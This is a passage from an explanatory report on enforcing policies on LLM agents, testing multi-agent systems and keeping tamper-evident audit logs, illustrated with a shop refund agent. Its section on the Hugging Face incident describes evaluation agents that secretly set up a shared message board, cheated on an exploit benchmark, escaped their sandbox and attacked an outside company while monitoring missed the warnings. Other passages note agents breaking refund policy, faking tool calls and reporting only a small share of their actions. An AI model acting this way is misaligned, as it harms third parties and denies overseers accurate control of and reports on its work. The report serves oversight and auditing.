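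On τ-bench, every run with Agent-C complied with the encoded policy. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 77.4% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.7%, though both models are now old. The share of tasks completed within the policy rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. For the smaller open model Qwen3-32B, the share on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%, compared with 37.4% under the AgentSpec rules described earlier.

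The Agent-C evaluation also includes 34 purpose-written tasks in which a customer pursues a forbidden goal. Agent-C allowed none of the harmful sequences, while unrestricted Sonnet 4.5 carried them out in over 20% of the retail cases. In one scenario, a customer who paid by credit card demands the refund through PayPal. Unrestricted Sonnet attempted the refund although its instructions prohibited it, but with Agent-C it refused and passed the case to a person.

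### A verified plan to return to

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses what happens after an action is blocked. Its system, Soteria, has the model write a plan before calling any tool. The plan is a graph in which each step has conditions that determine what comes next, and it can include ready-made procedures for standard tasks such as cancellations. An automatic verifier called Dafny then checks that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it satisfies the policy. In the paper's example, the verifier rejects a plan for cancelling a flight because no step checks whether the passenger has already flown.

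During the run, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but may depart from them. A monitor checks each proposed call against the rules and blocks violations. If the agent tried to issue a refund before the identity check, it would get the reason for the block and a plan whose next step is the identity check. If the verifier can't prove a plan within eight retries, Soteria uses the best partly verified one and warns the agent about the unproven rules. In one test with the ready-made procedures, 65 of 68 plans passed in full, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

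He, Desai and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from τ²'s airline and retail sets and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other tools. Soteria had no violations, and in the main results it had the highest safe success rate for every model on every benchmark. The table compares some of its results with those of the other two studies.

| System | Model and tasks | Safe success without enforcement | With enforcement |
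|---|---|---|---|
| Policy verifier | GLM-4-9B, τ-bench airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5, τ-bench | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Soteria | GPT-5.4-mini, τ² airline, mean of five runs | 35.2% | 50.8% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, τ² retail | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The rows are not a ranking of the systems, because the models, tasks and definitions of a violation all differ. The large gain for Opus on retail tasks has little to do with blocking. Without enforcement, Opus completed 53.5% of these tasks, including the ones in which it broke a rule. Making all of those runs compliant would have raised the safe success rate only from 46.5% to 53.5%. The other 37 points come from tasks that Opus completed only when it had a plan that specified which change to make. Without the plan, it failed these tasks mostly because it gathered the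 information and then handed the customer to a person instead of making the change.

On Toolathlon, Soteria raised Opus's safe success rate but lowered its overall completion rate from 30.2% to 18.6%. One of the rules there requires the agent to reread every file after writing it. A user who cares about the finished file but not this precaution would be better off without enforcement.

The same experiments indirectly test the verifier tax, because they included AgentSpec, which blocks actions without offering a plan. Compared with no enforcement, AgentSpec lowered the safe success rate in nine of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Eight of these drops were only one or two tasks, but for Opus on retail the rate fell from 46.5% to 37.7%. Adding Soteria's monitor to an agent that already had a verified plan raised the rate from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini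 3 Flash. So blocking seems to help an agent that has a plan for continuing and may harm one that doesn't. However, each result comes from a single run, and Soteria's developers also set up the competing systems.

When the team repeated one comparison five times with fewer planning retries, Soteria's lead over AgentSpec shrank to 2.8 percentage points (50.8% against 48.0%), with overlapping confidence intervals. Its compliance remained higher, at 100% against 91.2%. Soteria also cost about four times as much per airline task as the unguarded GPT-5.4-mini, because it writes a new plan after every customer message. On the single-request Toolathlon tasks, it cost less than half as much as unguarded Opus.

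### When the rules are wrong

A compliance rate of 100% means that no run broke the rules as written. Soteria uses the same formulas to block the agent's actions and to score its runs, so a perfect score is close to guaranteed. He, Desai and colleagues had a model draft the formulas and then checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. They still found and corrected wrong and missing rules while auditing the results, whereas a shop would have to find such errors in live use.

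Agent-C's payment rule leaves a small gap between the policy and the formula. The policy requires a refund to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the formula accepts the original payment method or any identifier that contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check whether the card exists or who owns it, so the guarantee holds only if another rule or the refund tool checks this.

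The airline rules in the Soteria study contain a larger gap. A passenger may cancel a business-class booking but not most cheaper ones. In a run without enforcement, an agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it. He, Desai and colleagues call this an unintended workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their published formulas for changes and cancellations seem to allow it if the agent rereads the upgraded booking and checks that the passenger hasn't flown. Soteria's monitor would have required the flight check and then allowed the cancellation.

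The guarantees also depend on the tools. Soteria assumes that each tool behaves as described, and stops the run if a result contradicts the description. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the records while it works. This assumption fails whenever a shop employee refunds an order by phone between the software's check and the agent's payment. The refund tool has to enforce R3, because only it can check for an earlier refund and issue the new one in a single operation.

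### Asking a person

Human approval is useful for actions that the rules can't settle, but each request costs time and attention. Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is, $r$ the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and $c$ the cost of asking. Ignoring wrong rejections, asking is worthwhile if

$$p\,r\,L > c$$

Suppose a review costs the shop $4, 2.5% of refunds are wrong, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. The shop should then have refunds above $200, the limit in R2, reviewed. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 20%, review saves money only for refunds above $800.

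The catch rate falls when requests are frequent, as it did among the paid testers in Anthropic's study over the course of a session. Medicine has a longer record of this problem. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, often with good reason, since many alerts were irrelevant. Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same patient visit. Lowering R2's limit from $200 to $50 could therefore let more bad large refunds through, because they would appear among many more small ones.

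The reviewer needs to see the exact amount, the order and the account that will receive the money. This evidence should come directly from the order and payment records, because the agent's summary may repeat its mistake or a customer's lie. The request should also include the rule that triggered it and what the shop can't undo afterwards. A reviewer who sees only "Approve refund?" and a green button 100 times a day will approve refunds without checking them.

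An approval should cover one action and expire. If the agent changes the amount from $250 to $270 after the employee has agreed, the software should ask for approval again. It should accept approval only from the employee's own account, so an out-of-office reply or a customer's claim that "your manager agreed" doesn't count. If nobody answers within the time limit, the refund stays blocked, and the agent tells the customer when a person will look at the case.

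## Validating several agents that work together

Suppose the shop adds a second refund agent, so that one answers emails and the other answers chat. A customer with a broken $64 kettle writes to both. In the constructed run below, both agents have already verified the customer's identity.

| Time | Email agent | Chat agent | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Looks up the order: no earlier refund | | $0 |
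| 10:03 | | Looks up the order: no earlier refund | $0 |
| 10:04 | Refunds $64 | | $64 |
| 10:05 | | Refunds $64 | $128 |

Each agent issued one refund, to a verified customer, using data two minutes old. A monitor that checks each agent's run separately against the five rules finds nothing wrong, but the order now has two refunds, which violates R3.

The refund tool can enforce R3, as it does when an employee refunds an order by phone, but other rules have no single tool that can enforce them. If the chat agent sends replacements instead of refunds, the customer may end up with both a refund and a new kettle, even though each tool acted only once. For such cases, the shop has to state each agent's obligations to the others.

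### What each agent assumes and guarantees

An assume-guarantee contract separates what an agent promises from what it expects of its surroundings, which include the other agents. Engineers already use such contracts for physical systems under software control. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply them to language-model agents. A contract has a set of observable facts, an assumption $A$ and a guarantee $G$. An agent $M$ fulfils it if

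$$[\![M]\!] \subseteq G \cup \overline{A}$$

where $[\![M]\!]$ is the set of everything the agent might do. In every run, either the agent keeps its guarantee or the assumption has failed.

A first attempt gives both refund agents the same contract. Each guarantees that it pays only if its latest lookup showed no refund, and that it pays at most once. Each assumes that nobody else refunds the order between its lookup and its payment. If both assumptions hold, so does R3. But the chat agent's guarantee allows it to pay at any time after a lookup that shows no refund, including during the two minutes between the email agent's lookup and payment. Neither agent's guarantee ensures that the other's assumption holds, so the two contracts together don't establish R3. The shop can find this problem by comparing the contracts, before any customer gets paid twice.

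A second attempt adds a register in which an agent must claim an order before working on it. The register guarantees that only one agent holds the claim at a time. Each agent guarantees that it looks up the order and pays only while it holds the claim, that it pays at most once and only if the lookup showed no refund, and that after paying it keeps the claim until the payment appears in the order record.

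Now suppose an order did receive two refunds. One agent must have released its claim before the other obtained it. By then the first payment was in the record, so the second agent saw it and could not pay without breaking its guarantee. Two refunds are therefore impossible as long as everyone keeps their guarantees:

$$G_{\text{email}} \land G_{\text{chat}} \land G_{\text{register}} \rightarrow \text{R3}$$

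The shop also has to check that the guarantees of the others imply each agent's assumption:

$$G_{\text{chat}} \land G_{\text{register}} \rightarrow A_{\text{email}} \qquad G_{\text{email}} \land G_{\text{register}} \rightarrow A_{\text{chat}}$$

Each agent's guarantee relies on the other's, but Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy showed in 1981 how to make such circular reasoning sound for safety properties. If each agent keeps its guarantee at the next step whenever the other has kept its own so far, neither can be the first to fail. The argument fails for liveness properties. Suppose the email agent must release its claim once the chat agent has answered the customer, and the chat agent must answer once it has the claim. Both can wait forever without violating their guarantees.

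The register can also delay orders. If a payment confirmation gets lost, the agent has to keep its claim, and nobody can work on the order until the payment appears or a person intervenes.

During a run, Xiao and colleagues' software, ContrAgent, reports failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees. If the register gave both agents the same claim, the shop would learn that the register, not the agents, was at fault. Xiao and colleagues evaluated ContrAgent on four benchmarks and found it competitive with model judges, but they describe their approach as only a first step towards combining the contracts of several agents. Dantas and colleagues found no study with a general method for combining the contracts of arbitrary groups of agents.

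### Free text and new agents

The proof depends on a register with a few fixed messages. If the agents wrote to each other in free text, "I'm on the kettle order" could be a claim, a progress report or an offer of help. Whether an agent holds the claim would then depend on how the message is interpreted, and a wrong interpretation would invalidate the proof.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists four types of error in handovers. In the shop, the email agent might not mention a failed identity check (data gap), "the order" might come to mean a different order (referential drift), $250 might arrive as $25 (signal corruption), or the case might go to an agent that has no refund tool (capability gap).

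It makes sense for agents to use free text for explanations and fixed fields for anything that changes what an agent may do, such as a claim or an approval. Software can then verify who sent the message and which order and amount it covers. Dantas and colleagues consider it feasible to check such a protocol for deadlocks and for ways of gaining extra permissions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a lighter method that checks concrete properties of messages during a run. This method is more practical in live use but leaves more cases unchecked, because it proves nothing about all possible conversations.

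If the shop adds a returns agent that can issue refunds but doesn't use the register, R3 can fail even if the other two agents keep every promise. The same can happen if an employee refunds orders by phone. With a register, each agent needs only one contract, whereas separate contracts between every pair of ten agents would total 45. The shop can also make the refund tool reject payments from anyone without a claim, so that a new agent can't bypass the contract.

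### Failures between agents

Double payment is only one possible failure. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) analyses 150 recorded runs with the help of expert annotators and identifies 14 types of failure, which form the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

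A language model then labelled a larger collection. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that it contains 1,642 runs from seven frameworks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* provides labels for 1,242 runs and reports agreement of 0.77 between the model and human experts. The shares below are those *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports for an earlier version with just over 200 runs. The examples are invented.

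| Category | Share | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 41.77% | Nobody told the chat agent that a second refund agent exists |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | The chat agent ignores the email agent's note about a failed identity check |
| Task verification | 21.30% | The approving agent signs off without opening the order |

These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often such systems fail. Many failures in the first category could also happen to a single agent with poor instructions. Cemri and colleagues also note that using several agents often brings only minimal gains on popular benchmarks, so the shop should first ask whether it needs the second agent.

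*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy but examines only conversations that ended in a wrong answer. It therefore can't show how often the same communication problems occur in conversations that reach a correct one. A monitor's designer would need that rate to estimate false alarms.

Paduraru and colleagues turn several of these failures into conditions that software can check during a run. For loops and deadlocks, they use the total of open subtasks, approvals and retries described earlier as a progress measure, $\Phi$. The software flags the run as stuck if it hasn't ended and

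$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) \ge \Phi(s_t) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ from } k \text{ to } k+w$$

Here $k$ is the first step of the window, and $w$ sets its length. The constructed examples below use $w = 4$, which gives five comparisons.

| Situation | Open work | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| The refund agent asks the courier agent, which asks the returns agent, which asks the refund agent, and so on | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Yes |
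| The approving agent keeps requesting a photo, which the refund agent won't ask for until it has approval | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Yes |
| The agent checks every hour whether an employee has approved a refund | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes, wrongly |
| One agent closes a subtask and another reopens it | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | **No** |

The last run makes no progress, but the measure falls at every second step. The shop could catch this by requiring a new lowest value within the window. It also needs an ordinary time limit, because two agents that are only waiting take no steps, so the window never fills. The measure also doesn't detect duplicated work. In the double refund, both agents finish their tasks and the amount of open work falls as it should.

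Another failure occurs when one agent relies on an unsupported claim by another. Paduraru and colleagues split the final response into $J$ separate claims and measure

$$H_{\text{prop}} = \frac{\text{claims without evidence that a later step uses}}{J}$$

Suppose the email agent writes that a photo shows the broken handle, although the customer never sent a photo, and the approving agent relies on this claim. If the response contains ten claims and three lack evidence, 30% of the claims are unsupported. But $H_{\text{prop}}$ is 10% if only this one of the three influenced a later step.

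*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a real case of this kind, in which a chain of agents estimated a probability and the later ones settled on a confident figure without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case, the agents' criticism of each other's answers suppressed a correct minority view. A second agent that reviews the first one's work is therefore not automatically a safeguard.

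### Changing the order of events and the roles

Timing determines whether the two refund agents pay twice. Each agent looks up the order and then pays, and these four actions can occur in six sequences. In two of them, one agent finishes before the other starts, and the second agent sees the refund. In the other four, both agents look up the order before either pays, and the customer gets $128. A test suite that runs one agent at a time produces only the two harmless sequences.

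To test the others, a tester can put a scheduler between the agents and their tools that holds each call until its turn. The number of possible orders grows quickly. Two agents with ten actions each have 184,756, and three such agents have about 5.5 trillion. Many orders are equivalent, though. Swapping two lookups changes nothing, for example, so the six orders reduce to three cases: the email agent first, the chat agent first, or both lookups first. Testers of concurrent software have long skipped equivalent orders. Doing so is riskier with language models, because an agent may respond differently when a message arrives earlier, even if its content is the same.

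Besides the delays and reordered notes described earlier, the framework of Paduraru and colleagues can make the agents' writes to shared memory collide. The agents' roles and the connections between them are part of the configuration, so a tester can also vary these while keeping the tasks the same. For example, the shop could swap the models behind the refund agent and the approving agent, remove the approving agent, or add a third refund agent.

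The framework then scores each agent by the share of its actions that its role doesn't permit. A low score can still include a serious violation. If the approving agent takes 50 actions and one of them is a refund it had no right to issue, its score is only 2%.

Testers can also check whether agents that are meant to work alone do so. They could leave a harmless note in a shared file store and see whether an agent answers it.

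### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. An internal research model was responsible for most of the attack. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

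The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating but believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack gained them nothing.

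Unlike in the double refund, many agents in this incident took steps clearly outside their task, and some recognised this. But the message board began in a similar way to the double refund. According to METR, posting on it required only the minimal permissions agents had for installing software. Each agent used access it was meant to have, and together they created a channel nobody had intended.

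The *specification* was based on the false assumption that each agent worked alone. It also gave the agents no safe way to abandon an impossible task, which OpenAI names as a key driver of the incident. Once they were in contact, agents adopted goals from one another. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A contract requiring agents to disregard one another's approvals would have formally prohibited this, although some agents declined to take part even without one.

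The agents' closed environment had been tested, but OpenAI says the agents combined previously unknown flaws to get out of it. OpenAI had also left out the protections it uses in its products, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of over 100. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls similar experiments preliminary. The report also shows that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the message board, so a lower limit might have reduced the problem but made the measurement less complete.

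*Isolation* blocked the direct routes between agents and to the internet, but it didn't block a shared service that the agents used to install software. When OpenAI rebuilt this service in early July, it unintentionally erased an earlier message board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

*Monitoring* produced several warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
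| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response did not grasp the board's significance |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service | OpenAI took it offline and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
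| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to the attack the next day |

The last alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's monitors that read the models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so its claim is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, as the 27 June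 alert shows. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A simpler monitor could have checked the assumption directly. If agents are not supposed to exchange messages, the first message is a violation, and a check on the shared service could in principle detect it without judging the agents' intentions.

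The records were good enough to reconstruct most of what happened. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. Many transcripts have small gaps, and about 7% contain tool calls that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their agreement excluded the question of how well the safeguards had worked, so the published account of the safeguards rests largely on OpenAI's own reports.

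## Recording runs so that they can be reconstructed

Investigators could reconstruct most of the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts. For that purpose, the transcripts mainly had to show what the agents did. If an auditor asks about a $250 refund, the shop also has to show that the agent had permission to issue it, under which rule and on whose authority. A debugging trace, which engineers use to find the cause of a fault, often leaves out this information.

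Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the difference with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment before it is sent, through a server that records the recipient and a fingerprint of the file. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, and the mail system's log contains the delivery. An engineer would find nothing wrong with this trace. But the approval server has no record of a matching approval, so if its log is complete, the email broke the policy.

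An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares reports with logs for 5,115 sessions and finds that, on average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the session's actions. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims.

### What the record of one refund contains

The constructed record below is for a $250 refund, which needs approval under R2.

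| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Refund agent 2.3, run 8841, exact model version | The agent's software |
| Delegation path | Head of customer service to refund agent, no helper agents | Permission server |
| Action and arguments | Refund $250 on order 5521 to the card used for the purchase | Refund tool |
| Data sources | Order record, version 7, read at 14:05; identity check passed at 14:06 | Order database, identity tool |
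| Rules checked | R1, R2, R3 and R5, from version 12 of the policy | Mediator |
| Verdict | Allowed at 14:17, with order data 12 minutes old | Mediator |
| Approval | Employee 31, at 14:16, for this order, amount and card | Approval service |
| Outcome | Payment 9907 completed at 14:18 | Payment provider |

The version numbers matter because everything they refer to can change. If the shop raises R2's limit to $300 next month, an auditor who has only the new policy won't understand why anyone asked for approval. The arguments tie the approval to this one refund, but Zhao points out that even a draft standard for authorising agents, which requires logs to include the requested action, doesn't require arguments such as the recipient.

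The last column is as important as the others. If the agent writes all eight fields itself, the record is only the agent's own account of the run, however detailed.

Paduraru and colleagues make their message-action traces more useful by giving each link between a claim and its evidence a type, such as "supports" or "derived from", and by including in each verdict the severity of a violation and the response to it, such as a retry or a block.

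### What OpenTelemetry covers

Many companies already collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and formats for them. A trace consists of *spans*, each describing one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define attributes for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the model, the data source and the number of tokens used. For tool calls, the *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* add the tool's name and an identifier for the call. The call's arguments and results are optional because they may contain sensitive information. By default, a trace would therefore show that the agent called the refund tool, but not the order or the amount refunded.

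These lists include an attribute for the data source's identifier but none for its version or age, and none for permissions, rules, verdicts, approvals or delegation. The shop can add its own attributes, but an outsider's software won't be able to interpret them. The conventions are also unfinished. They moved in June 2026 to a separate repository that had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

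Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for agents on the Kubernetes platform, would fill part of the gap. It adds attributes that record whether a policy check allowed or denied an action and which rule decided, and it passes on the identity of the user who delegated authority. In its example, an agent tries to delete a customer's data, and a gateway (software between the agent and its tools) blocks the call. The agent's own span has the status "OK", while the gateway's has a permission error. Someone who read only the agent's span could conclude that the data had been deleted. The proposal has no attribute for human approval, so the shop would still need its own for R2.

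Tracing systems can also keep only a sample of traces. A sample may be enough to find a recurring fault, but not to show that every large refund had an approval.

### Hash chains and signatures

Even a complete record is weak evidence if someone can edit it without being detected. The usual protection relies on a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint.

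In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, i,\, e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, written in a fixed format, and $H$ is the hash function SHA-256. The constructed example below uses invented four-character hashes, whereas real ones have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
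|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identity check failed | 0000 | 7a1c |
| 2 | Refund of $64 issued | 7a1c | e95b |
| 3 | Customer informed | e95b | 30d8 |

Suppose an employee changes "failed" to "passed" in entry 1. The entry now hashes to b442, which doesn't match the stored 7a1c. If the employee replaces the stored hash too, entry 2 still refers to 7a1c. The employee therefore has to recompute entry 2 and then entry 3, whose hash changes from 30d8 to 91f6.

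The forged chain is still valid, because anyone can compute hashes. An auditor can detect the forgery only with a copy of 30d8 stored somewhere the employee can't reach. The auditor also needs that copy if the employee deletes entry 3, since the first two entries still form a valid chain. The shop should therefore regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as a timestamping service or a public log. Even if it does so every hour, someone can still rewrite the entries made since the last copy.

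*Signatures* make forgery harder. The refund tool signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The employee would now also need the private key. But if the shop runs the refund tool, the shop has that key and can sign a false history. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces a partial remedy to Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, who designed a log that regularly replaces the key and destroys the old one, protecting entries written before an intruder takes over the machine.

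For large logs, software can instead arrange the hashes in a tree, repeatedly combining them in pairs until only one remains. The shop can then prove that a refund is in a log of a million entries by revealing about 20 hashes and none of the other entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines such trees with encrypted entries so that the operator can disclose events one at a time.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the log. To prevent this, the mediator and the tools can send their entries to a separate service that accepts additions but no changes. This doesn't protect the log from the shop, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator controls the log.

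### Events that nobody logged

A valid chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since someone outside received the latest hash. It doesn't show that the entries were true when written or that the log is complete, with an entry for every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

A record can be missing entries even when nobody has tampered with it, and hashing it won't restore them. *Hearsay* (2026) examines records written by agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and finds that 33 of 395 would mislead a reader. Of these, 31 came from one harness, SWE-agent, mostly because its records left out some tool calls when the model made several at once.

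To find gaps in the agent's log, the shop needs a second record that the agent doesn't write. Suppose the log has 199 refunds for March and the payment provider's record has 200. Matching them one by one reveals a refund that is missing from the log. The shop should also look for logged refunds that the provider has no record of, because the totals would still be equal if there were one error of each kind. Zhao takes this distinction from financial auditing, where auditors check separately that recorded events happened and that every event is on record.

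Comparing two records can't reveal an event missing from both. If the agent finds a way to grant store credit, which involves neither the refund tool nor the payment provider, the records will still match.

### What Proof of Execution checks

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, combine permission, tamper-evidence and replay in a single test. Both work for AlphaBitCore, the company whose engineers supported the design. Their input is a triple $(C, T, R)$. $C$ is a mandate that specifies on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do and for how long. (They call it a contract, but it isn't a checkable condition like R1.) $T$ is the signed record of events, and $R$ contains what someone would need to replay the run. A record counts as valid if it is well formed and passes five checks:

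| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Start of the run | A signed permission comes first, and the mandate is in force |
| Each lasting or external change | The gateway signed an earlier permission that covers this kind of action |
| Each refusal | No lasting change follows in the same branch of the run |
| History | The hashes, signatures and order of entries are intact |
| Replay data | The recorded versions, policy, random seeds and inputs match their hashes |

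The second check establishes that the gateway allowed the action, but not that it applied the policy correctly. If the gateway misapplies R2 and lets a $250 refund through without approval, the record is still valid. The check also looks only at the kind of action, so as written, a permission for "issue refund" would cover $900 as well as $250 unless developers include the amount in the definition of the permitted action. Finally, the check requires each change to have one gateway decision but apparently doesn't prevent the same decision from being used for two changes, so the double refund could pass.

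Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on how often an attacker can produce a valid record of a run that broke one of the system's guarantees, such as leaving no lasting effects after a refusal:

$$\Pr[\text{valid record of a bad run}] \le \text{negligible} + \epsilon_{\text{tc}} + \epsilon_{\text{dep}} + \epsilon_{\text{clock}}$$

The negligible term is the chance of forging a signature or finding two texts with the same hash. The other terms are the chances that a lasting change goes unrecorded, that an input to the run is missing from the replay data, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. These three matter most in practice, but the paper gives no values for them. The proof also assumes that the signing keys of the gateway and the recorder are safe, so it offers an outsider little protection against a dishonest organization that holds those keys.

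Their most useful idea for the shop is to reduce unrecorded changes by giving only one component the credentials to make lasting changes and requiring it to receive a sealed log entry before each one. This fails if employees can also issue refunds by phone with their own credentials. Because the entry precedes the payment, a crash between the two leaves a record of a refund that never happened, so the shop still needs the payment provider's confirmation.

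The evaluation used a prototype on one computer. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which increased the running time by 66% for the smallest task (4.1 milliseconds without it) and by 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel tasks. Rhodes and Kang then tampered with the records by inserting changes that had bypassed the gateway and by altering, reordering or deleting entries, with 10,000 trials for each type of attack. The validator rejected every manipulated record and no genuine one. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that this follows from the design, since the validator checks for missing permissions and broken hashes. They didn't test stolen keys, and the bypasses they inserted were visible in the record, whereas a change that leaves no entry would be harder to detect.

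A valid record also doesn't mean that the action was sensible. If the mandate allows the agent to refund any amount to anyone, even a disastrous refund can have a valid record.

### Replaying a recording and running the model again

Rhodes and Kang also prove that replaying a valid record produces the same result, provided that the replay software is deterministic and no input is missing. The proof covers replays in which the software reads the model's outputs and the tool replies from the record in order, and recomputes only what ordinary code did. For the $250 refund, it would check again whether the amount exceeds the limit and how old the order data were. An auditor can verify the verdicts this way, and the shop can try a new rule on last month's runs. Since the model doesn't run, the replay can't show what the agent would do today.

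Running the model again on the same inputs answers that question, but the second run may diverge from the first because of the model's randomness. Fixing the random seed only makes the same result "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry, and servers that process several requests together can round numbers slightly differently. The provider may also have updated the model under the same name. If each step had an independent 98% chance of matching the original, a ten-step run would match completely 82% of the time and a 50-step run 36% of the time.

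Once a tool call differs from the recorded run, the shop needs a simulator to supply the replies, because the live tools might pay the customer again. It also needs a simulator when it turns failures into tests.

Comparing a second run with the record therefore can't prove that the record is forged or genuine. If the shop runs an open model on its own machines, it can reduce the uncertainty by recording the seed and a hash of the model's weights. *AUDITA* (2026) uses both fields and traces them to an older system that logged a program's random choices. With a commercial model, the shop usually has to rely on the version name the provider reports.

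### Storage and personal data

A standard record of eight events in the Proof of Execution prototype takes about 1.1 kilobytes after compression, or 330 megabytes a month at 10,000 runs a day. This excludes captured inputs such as retrieved documents and tool replies, which Rhodes and Kang say may add ten to a hundred times as much, or roughly 3 to 33 gigabytes a month. Even 33 gigabytes a month is cheap to store. Elsewhere they say that captured inputs make up most of the 1.1 kilobytes, which contradicts their table.

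Personal data are a more serious problem. A refund log can contain addresses, card details and a customer's account of a burn from a broken kettle. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts and outputs by default, partly for legal reasons. For production systems that handle sensitive data, they recommend storing this content separately, with its own access controls, and keeping only a reference in the trace. Paduraru and colleagues propose storing identifiers, hashes and redacted parameters.

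Hashing personal data doesn't make it anonymous. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer can hash them all within minutes and find the one that matches. Including a key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete old data without invalidating a chain that reveals every deletion. The software stores sensitive content in encrypted form and computes each entry's hash from a fingerprint of the content and the decision. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content but keeps the entry, and it records the erasure in the same chain. An auditor can still see that the agent issued a refund and what the verdict was.

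The facts the shop kept outside the erased part determine what an auditor can check afterwards. If the age of the order data was in the erased part, nobody can recheck R5. The shop should therefore keep amounts, times, rule versions and verdicts longer than the conversation. Auditors still won't be able to answer some questions, such as whether an employee approved a refund because the customer had lied.

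### Records held by several companies

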